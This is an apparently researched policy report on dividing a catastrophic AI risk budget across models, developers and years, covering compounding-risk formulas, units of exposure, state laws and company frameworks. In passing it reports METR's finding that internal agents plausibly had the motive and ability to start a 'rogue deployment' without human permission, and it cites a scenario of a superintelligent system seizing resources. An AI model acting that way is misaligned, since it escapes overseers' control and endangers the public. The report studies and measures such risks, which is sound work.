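# Allocating a catastrophic risk budget across AI models, developers and time

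## What a catastrophic risk budget is

A catastrophic risk budget is the highest total probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that a society will accept over some period. The society divides this total among AI models, the companies that build them, countries or years. Older industries offer precedents for setting such a limit. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*).

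Total risk matters because a regulator can approve every model as safe enough and still end up with a total that nobody accepted. Suppose the regulator lets developers release any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is no more than 0.1%, and they release 200 models over ten years, each at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model can appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws a comparison with banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulation addressed the soundness of individual banks but dealt poorly with risks building up across all of them. Mehta argues that tests of dangerous capabilities and companies' own safety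 policies likewise target single models or single release decisions. The comparison is a better guide to this gap in coverage than to its remedy, because banks have long records of losses to calibrate against and AI developers have no record of catastrophes.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a society will accept at most a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years, where a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people. Five frontier developers (companies or state bodies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) each release four models a year. That makes 20 releases a year and 200 over the decade. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk or a proposal for how much to accept.

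The simplest way to divide the budget is equally. Split among developers, it gives each one 0.02% for the decade, or one in 5,000. Split by time, it gives each year 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Split among releases, it gives each one 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. This per-release figure limits per-release risk, the probability that one released model causes a catastrophe during the period counted. The 0.1% limits cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe across all releases and years. The imaginary regulator above applied 0.1% to each model, which allowed each one 200 times its equal share of the budget.

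### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A harm above a stated level of severity | An event that kills at least a million people |
| Severity | How much harm an event does | A million deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Probability | The chance that an event happens within a stated period | One in a thousand over ten years |
| Risk tolerance | The highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a society or company is willing to accept | At most 0.1% over ten years |
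| Hazard rate | The probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened | 0.01% during year six, if the first five years passed safely |
| Absolute risk | The whole risk that a model or industry poses, not compared with anything else | With every current model in use, the chance of a catastrophic attack is three in a million |
| Marginal risk | The difference a model makes to risk relative to a chosen baseline | Without the newest model the chance would be two in a million, so that model adds one in a million |

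A catastrophic risk budget is a risk tolerance treated as a fixed total to be divided. How strict it is depends heavily on how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, set a low threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises their definition as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A 0.1% ceiling over ten years would be very demanding for harms of that size, because ordinary industrial accidents sometimes cause them. The same ceiling looks generous for human extinction, because a 0.1% chance of killing about eight billion people is an expected loss of about eight million lives.

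Anterola and colleagues recommend measuring risks of deliberate misuse by expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. They multiply the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does, then add up the results for the different routes of attack. This puts large and small harms on one scale, so a 1% chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as a 0.001% chance of a million deaths. Both come to ten expected deaths, but many people would fear the second more. A catastrophic risk budget avoids trading severity against probability because it fixes the severity first and rations only the probability.

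The distinction between absolute and marginal risk needs more care because companies often report marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that are used for comparison: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. According to the paper, marginal risk is appealing because absolute risk is hard to quantify. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk, but a comparison can still be meaningful when neither absolute risk is known.

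For a budget, though, the choice of baseline can hide the total risk. If five developers each measure their model against the other four, and all five models are equally dangerous, each may truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk. Absolute risk can also rise without any single assessment showing it if each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and lists as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that stays sensitive to accumulation across the industry. A budget has to count absolute risk, or at least marginal risk against a fixed baseline, such as a world without modern AI.

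### Ord's budget for the whole future

Engineers have long divided a permitted failure rate among the parts of a machine. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to humanity as a whole. The book is about existential risks, which Ord defines as risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and describes risk as a non-renewable resource to divide among generations, in a passage quoted in Michael Aird's post *What is existential security*.

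Ord's reasoning depends on the difference between a low risk and a falling one. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on forever, the chance of surviving every century would be 99% × 99.1% × 99.19% × …, or about 90.46%. The risks for each century add up to exactly 10%, so a finite budget can cover an endless series of centuries. Aird adds that if the future has an end date, a small enough constant risk can also fit inside a budget. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year for a trillion years adds up to only about 1%.

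A budget for AI is much narrower than Ord's. It covers one source of risk over a few years, and the harm it limits may fall far short of ending humanity's prospects. It is also difficult to divide in a way that a budget shared among centuries is not, because the parties that want shares exist at the same time and compete with each other. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to continuously monitor an AI system's risk, avoids this difficulty too. It sets a budget equal to the sum of three allowances, for datasets, hardware and models, and the system's estimated risk must stay at or below that sum. One organisation can move allowance from its hardware to its data as it likes, whereas rival developers have no common owner who could move allowance between them.

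### Size, division and checking

A working budget requires decisions about how large the total should be, how to divide it, and how to check that each party keeps to its share. It helps to consider these decisions separately.

The size of the budget is a judgement about how much risk a society will accept in return for the benefits of AI. Campos and colleagues call the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems its risk tolerance, and argue that in principle regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Neither position determines how large the budget should be, and a society could choose 0.1% or 0.001% without deciding who may use it.

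This report covers how to divide a catastrophic risk budget, including what the limits should apply to, who should receive how much, and when they may use it. Some divisions are easier to check than others. Checking a limit on the number of releases only requires counting them, while checking a limit on the total probability of catastrophe from each developer requires an estimate that outsiders have reason to trust. A fair division that nobody can check might protect people less than a cruder one that can be checked.

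### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most existing limits on frontier AI do not specify probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold states a likelihood and a severity. For example, the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold names a capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and requires safeguards or a halt once a model has it.

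Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but think developers can evaluate capability thresholds more reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Capability is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can reach through a programming interface. The factor falls below 1 when the developer vets users, and can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. The same model can therefore stay within a risk threshold under one form of release and exceed it under another.

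Only a risk threshold can serve as a budget, because a budget has to be divisible. A 0.1% risk can be split into five shares of 0.02%, but a capability threshold such as "can guide a novice through making a biological weapon" can't be split among five developers. Developers can still use capability thresholds in their daily work. Campos and colleagues relate risk tolerance, level of capability and strength of safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. If a developer's share of the budget is treated as its risk tolerance, a smaller share requires stronger safeguards at the same level of capability, and a developer with weak safeguards would have to stop at a lower level of capability.

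### Whether anyone can measure such probabilities

The main objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to ration them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that work on catastrophic AI risk has produced increasingly detailed scenarios but few methods for assigning probabilities to them, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The nuclear industry's methods transfer badly because they rely on listing the ways a reactor might fail and giving each a probability, and no such list is complete for a general-purpose model working in open-ended settings.

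Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any quantitative limit. Cybercrime is far better documented, but their cyber model still relies on a wide estimate of worldwide damage, $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The model's other inputs are mostly the researchers' own illustrative assumptions.

A clean record would not help much either. If none of the 200 releases in the running example caused a catastrophe, and all carried the same independent risk, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the risk per release was below about 1.5%. The equal share is 0.0005%, which is 3,000 times smaller.

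Defenders of explicit limits concede most of this, but they reply that any set of limits divides up risk, whether or not anyone states the division. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make such choices implicitly. Campos and colleagues argue similarly that a developer that decides how much protection its safeguards must provide has set a risk tolerance, in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability thresholds can also hide a risk tolerance.

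The running example supports the reply. Suppose the regulator refuses to name any probability and only requires every model to pass the same tests. Each model that passes still carries some unknown risk, which we assume is the same for all. If the five developers each release four models a year, each accounts for a fifth of the total risk. If one of them moves to eight releases a year, its share rises to a third and the total grows by about a fifth. The regulator has allowed both changes without changing its rules, and we can see this without knowing how risky any of the models is.

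That seems to me enough to make division a question worth asking, but it leaves open whether writing the numbers down improves matters.

A stated risk figure can make an approval seem better supported by evidence than it is. Delay also carries risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

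Raman and colleagues favor acting, with "good, not perfect" thresholds and a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. In the running example, a regulator who suspected that risk estimates might be ten times too low could allocate only a tenth of the budget, or 0.01% for the decade. An equal share for each release would then be one in two million. If the estimates turned out to be accurate, developers would have held back models that the full budget would have allowed.

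## How small risks add up over many releases and years

The simplest way to combine the risks of many releases is to start with the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. A release with probability p of causing one has probability 1 − p of causing none. If the releases are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all n turn out safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The rest is the cumulative risk:

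cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the running example, n is 200 releases over a decade. If each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of a decade without one is 0.999^200, or 81.9%, which leaves an 18.1% chance of at least one. If a regulator tightened the limit tenfold, to 0.01% per release, this would fall to 2.0%, which is still twenty times the budget.

Solving the formula for p gives the per-release limit that fits a budget B:

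p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

With a budget of 0.1% and 200 releases, the limit per release is 5.0025 in a million. Dividing 0.1% by 200 gives 5 in a million, and the difference is too small to measure.

### When adding is good enough

Adding the risks overstates the total because it counts a future more than once if two or more releases would each have caused a catastrophe. Such futures are very rare when the total is small. The error is roughly half the square of the sum, so it is negligible when the sum is 0.1% and noticeable when it is 20%, where the true figure is 18.1%. For 200 releases at 1% each, addition gives an impossible 200% and the formula gives 86.6%. The sum is never too low, even if models share flaws and tend to fail together, so a regulator who adds the risks errs on the side of caution.

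Releases will also differ in risk. The exact method is to multiply together each release's chance of safety, but when the risks are small, adding them still works. Suppose that 190 of the 200 releases carry a risk of one in a million each and the other ten carry 0.01% each. Those ten alone use up the whole 0.1% budget. A regulator who looked at a typical release would find that its risk was a fifth of the limit and miss the problem, because the total depends on the average risk, which a few dangerous models can raise far above the typical one.

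Small risks also add up within a single model, which might cause a catastrophe in many different ways. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks that five AI companies had published by early 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept. Anthropic's framework required a case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, but Collman and colleagues point out that this does not establish how much risk those threats pose together. Fifty such threats, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, would use up a release's entire share of the budget.

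### Risk that builds up by the month

Some dangers depend on time rather than on the number of releases. For these the natural measure is the hazard rate. If H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period (its integral, if it changes continuously), then

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The economist Li Gan works an example: a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11% (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). The rate does not have to be constant. A hazard of 0.03% a year for two years and 0.005% a year for the next eight fits the 0.1% budget as well as 0.01% a year throughout.

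The formula can be used to check proposed limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could eventually hold each company to less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors, though the number is only an example. Five companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 45% in a year. Three would reach about 42% in 18 months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the proposal, expects it to take that long to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at full speed. A 0.1% budget over ten years would leave each of five companies about 1.7 in a million per month, 6,000 times less than the 1% limit. That limit looks less lax beside the group's illustration of full-speed development, which ends in catastrophe 75% of the time.

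### Replacing a model or adding one

Counting 200 releases treats each new model as an addition to the risk, but developers often retire an old model when they release its successor. How much retiring the old model reduces the risk depends on the source of the danger. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model in use and grows with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the size of the advance.

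Suppose each release in the running example carries a one-off risk of two in a million, and each model in use adds one in a million per month. Over the decade, the one-off risks from the 200 releases add up to 0.04%. If every new model replaces its developer's previous one, five models are in use at any time. That makes 600 model-months, which add 0.06%, for a total of 0.1%. If the developers instead keep every model in service, the number in use climbs from 5 to 200. That makes 12,300 model-months and raises the total risk to about 1.3%.

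A safer replacement can therefore reduce risk by more than its own release adds, although it can't restore the part of the risk budget that the old model has already used. The reduction also depends on the old model going out of use, which its developer can't ensure once the parameters are public. Step hazard also limits the benefit of releasing less often. A developer that released half as many models, each twice as big an advance, would create the same total step hazard as before.

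### What a clean record proves

The 1.5% ceiling on the risk per release after 200 safe releases comes from the statistical "rule of three". If an event hasn't happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in n trials, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

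If an industry made 20 releases a year, each with a 1.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, it would have a 95% chance of causing at least one within a decade. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per release is below about 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 5 in a million would take 600,000 safe releases, or 30,000 years at the same rate.

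A clean record is weak evidence even for choosing between two specific levels of risk. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe or a risk of 5 in a million. The chance of 200 releases over a decade without a catastrophe is 81.9% at the higher risk and 99.9% at the lower one. After such a decade, the observer should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to only 55%. This also assumes that the risk per release stays the same, but the models released in year ten may be far more capable than the earlier models in the record.

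### Whether safety improves fast enough

Any constant risk becomes a near certainty with enough repetitions, but risks can fall over time. Assuming a constant risk would seem to condemn air travel, which became safer as engineers learned from experience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, similarly rejects the picture of AI risk as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, though not zero.

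The risk per release, p, may not be constant, but the formula also works when p falls. If p falls by a fixed percentage with each release, total risk stays within the budget only if that percentage is large enough. The table shows the percentage needed to keep the total risk from 200 releases within 0.1%.

| Risk of the first release | Total with no improvement | Fall needed with each release | Same fall over a year |
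|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.1% | No rate is fast enough | No rate is fast enough |
| 0.05% | 9.5% | 50% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.0005% | 0.1% | None | None |

A first release with a 0.1% risk uses up the whole budget, so learning from experience afterwards can't keep the total within it. If the first release's risk is 0.001%, ordinary progress is enough. The objection therefore works if AI models start out fairly safe or if developers learn very quickly. Whether either is true is an empirical question.

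Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the hazard. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), uses an illustrative scenario in which each year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. For releases that start at 0.01%, that rate would cut the decade's total from 2.0% to 0.2%, which is still twice the budget. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If growing capability tripled the hazard each year, it would cancel this reduction. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month full-speed run comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

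Slowing down gives safety research more time. When Gan replaces a race between three companies with a common rule on how much computing power they devote to capability research, the run takes 69 months instead of 18 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. That supports Amodei's view that choices matter a great deal, but 4.1% is still 41 times the budget in the running example. Lifland (2026) replies to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks this probably requires international coordination, because the US lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed. Gan's result is consistent with this reply but doesn't independently support it, because the scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

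### Catastrophes that no single release causes

The catastrophes discussed so far each come from a particular release or model. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a catastrophe can also build up gradually. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources for a goal of its own. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

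In the decisive case, one system that reaches almost everywhere causes damage that accelerates unchecked. In the accumulative case, many systems do local damage, which spreads through particular sectors and gets worse where it combines with damage from elsewhere.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical infrastructure, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

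It would be hard to say which release caused the collapse. The compounding formula needs a separate probability for each release, but most of the models in the scenario could never have caused a collapse alone. Instead, they made the next shock more dangerous. Suppose one large shock hits society each year, and in the first year it has a 0.001% chance of turning into a catastrophe. If that chance stayed the same, the total over ten years would be about 0.01%. If unrepaired damage doubles the chance every year, the total is about 1%, a hundred times more. The hazard-rate formula still gives the right total if someone knows how fast the hazard rises, but it can't divide that total among releases, because the harm from each depends on what the others have already done.

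The order of events also matters when risks interact, whereas separate risks multiply to the same total in any order. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes accumulation as "more than a count of small failures". For example, repeating an answer can make it more believable. Accumulation does not always make things worse, because a later correction can undo earlier harm. The paper's main cases are flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy in conversations with chatbots. These harms are far less severe than mass death, so the paper is better evidence that such feedback could occur than that it could become catastrophic.

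Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered. The budget in the running example counts any event that kills a million people, whether or not the damage is permanent, so an event as deadly as COVID-19, which killed several million, would count.

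Accumulating effects may be too complex to predict, which is a more serious difficulty for a budget. Kasirzadeh accepts this complexity and proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share warning signs, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. Until such monitoring produces usable estimates, a regulator could reserve part of the budget for harm that no single release causes. Reserving half would cut the risk limit for each of the 200 releases to 2.5 in a million.

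## What a risk limit is counted per, and why current rules count per model

A limit of 5 in a million per release keeps the running example within its 0.1% budget only if developers make no more than 200 releases. The release is the unit of exposure here, meaning the thing a regulator counts when it sets a limit. Aviation regulators count flight hours. The options for AI include models, releases, calendar years, developers, amount of use, computing power and levels of capability.

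The table below divides the same budget equally by each of these units in turn. It uses the 200 releases over ten years and some invented quantities. Each developer releases one new model a year, followed by three updated versions. People hold ten trillion conversations with the models over the decade. Training each release takes 10^27 arithmetic operations on average, and every developer passes through five levels of capability.

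| Unit | Equal share | How the total could grow with everyone inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 in a million | Each developer makes eight releases a year: 0.2% |
| Model, with all its versions | 20 in a million | Each developer brings out two new models a year: 0.2% |
| One developer for one year | 20 in a million | A sixth developer joins: 0.12% |
| Calendar year, all developers together | 100 in a million | It could not grow within the decade |
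| A billion conversations | 0.1 in a million | People use AI ten times as much: 1% |
| 10^26 training operations | 0.5 in a million | Training takes three times the computing power: 0.3% |
| One developer reaching one capability level | 40 in a million | A sixth developer joins: 0.12% |

When a regulator sets a risk limit per unit, such as a model or a developer, the total risk it allows depends on how many units there are, so it has to rely on a forecast of that number. Only a limit on the whole industry's risk per calendar year avoids this, and it leaves open who may use the allowance.

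### How developers could game each unit

Counting by model or by release suits dangers that come from the new system itself, such as an untested capability. Its weakness is that developers decide where one model ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer has a model with a risk of 15 in a million, three times the limit per release. The developer could sell it as three products, one for coding, one for biology and one for everything else. If each carried a third of the risk, all three would pass, and society would still face 15 in a million. Where assessments are slow and expensive, developers have the opposite incentive, and may keep altering one model under the same name to avoid having a new release to assess. A regulator can counter the first tactic by treating all versions of one trained model as a single model, and the second by counting any large change as a new release.

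A developer could also avoid a per-release limit by not releasing the model. Companies already use their strongest models for their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A regulator that counts only releases would count no risk from such agents until the company released them.

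An annual limit for each developer can cover internal models, and it removes the gain from splitting a release, because every version draws on the same allowance. A developer might still try to split the company, for example by moving its biology models into a subsidiary and claiming a second allowance of 20 in a million. California's SB 53 closes a similar gap by counting affiliates' revenue toward the size threshold for its stricter duties.

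If the whole industry shares one annual allowance, no developer is responsible for staying within it. The first developer to release a model in January can use up the year's 100 in a million, which gives developers a reason to rush. The annual total also depends on whether the regulator counts all of a model's risk in the year of release or counts it as the danger arises, because a model released on 31 December creates most of its risk in later years.

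Amount of use is a better measure for misuse, since a model with a billion users gives far more people a chance to try something terrible than a model with a thousand. But conversations are a crude measure of use, because a one-line question would count the same as a week of unsupervised work by an AI agent. Developers might also report only what paying customers do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those chats would add 133 million to a count of unfiltered use but would not change the number of releases.

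Computing power is probably the easiest unit for outsiders to verify, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each increase threefold, so "effective" scale increases ninefold. A limit in raw operations would count only the threefold increase in computing power. A developer could also keep training the same and let the finished model use more computing power on each problem.

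For some years Anthropic tried to cover both routes. Its October 2024 policy called for comprehensive testing after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or after six months of improvements made after training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

Capability levels track the danger most closely, but someone has to judge when a model has reached one, usually the developer. Under Anthropic's older policy, crossing a threshold could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company came to see this as an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Developers can also revise the levels. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in February, April and July 2026. The July version clarified that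 the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

Anthropic had a reason for that change, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But the unit still changed while the company was approaching the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

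### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen the model as the unit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a safety report before it puts such a model on the market. While the model is among its most capable, the signatory updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to each risk and to the model's overall risk.

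The Code therefore has developers consider one model's risks together, which partly addresses the problem of many small threats adding up to a large one. But it assesses each model separately, so a company with four acceptable models has met its duties without anyone having to check whether the four are acceptable together.

SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version, by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. These summaries cover models that a count of releases would miss, but the law sets no maximum for the risk they describe. Its definition of catastrophic risk is limited to harm from a single incident, so it leaves out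 the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

How strongly SB 53 binds companies depends heavily on what they write in their own frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

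New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An annual audit of a company comes closer to counting risk per developer-year than anything in the other three texts. But none of the four caps the probability of catastrophe, either for a company's models together or for the industry, so auditors have no total to check against.

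### What the companies commit to

The frameworks that the laws rely on do not supply the missing figure. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, derived from Campos and colleagues' adaptation of risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher first scored three of the groups and a second scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency.

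Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18% and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Some of the gap to 100% is because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

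Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, the part that matters most for a budget, with 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies had described the harm they wanted to avoid. OpenAI defined severe harm as starting at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For misuse, xAI named more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither said what probability of such harm it would consider too high, and no company in the study combined a severity with a probability. None documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

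The grades are based on published documents, so a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that promises a lot. This matters less for dividing the risk budget than it might seem, because a risk tolerance that a company doesn't publish can't be added to other companies' tolerances.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks on capability thresholds. OpenAI ties safeguards to "High" and "Critical" capability, and the April 2025 version of its framework also covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind tests for "critical capability levels", which it associates with a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. It explicitly declined to set criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Neither framework adds up the risks of several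 models that have each passed.

Most companies were also vague about when they would test. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic specified how often it would run evaluations in terms of both time and computing power. The South Korean company Naver promised to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. These scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

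### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The rewritten policy moves partway from assessing risk per model to assessing it per company. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one with each release. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

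Anthropic includes an internal model in its reports only if it determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each type of threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and then gives an overall assessment. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

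This captures what a check at release would miss. Older models stay in the assessment while they are in public use, and a lapse in safeguards counts even if no new model is involved. Anthropic disclosed the unfiltered contractor chats in the August 2026 report. The Next Web reported that, in the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to sell. A per-release assessment would not have been due for Model 2.

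Even so, a Risk Report describes risk as of a single date. The August report was published on the 14th but has a coverage date of 15 July, and the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that *Opus 5* was released to the public after that date. The reports also leave out some kinds of risk. The August report analyses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund observe that the 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. That may be because Anthropic thinks these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a budget for catastrophes of any kind would need an estimate for them, even a small one.

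A bigger problem for budgeting is that Anthropic gives its ratings in words and does not carry them forward from one report to the next. Suppose that "low" meant a risk of no more than 0.01% in six months. A company could truthfully give itself that rating in 20 reports over ten years and accumulate a risk of about 0.2%, twice what the society in the running example accepts from everyone. Five such companies would use up the society's budget in the first year and reach about 1% over the ten years.

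Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It offers recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose risks anyway, the policy requires it to explain the comparison, but does not limit the combined risk.

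### How far outsiders could confirm the rating

Anthropic largely grades its own work in these reports, which Williams and Freund criticize. The policy requires outside review in two cases. The first is when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review, though that review may stay private. Anthropic has also sought reviews that the policy did not require, and these give some idea of how reliable a company-level rating is.

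In the automated-research section of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim was also becoming outdated, because it did not cover the newer Mythos Preview.

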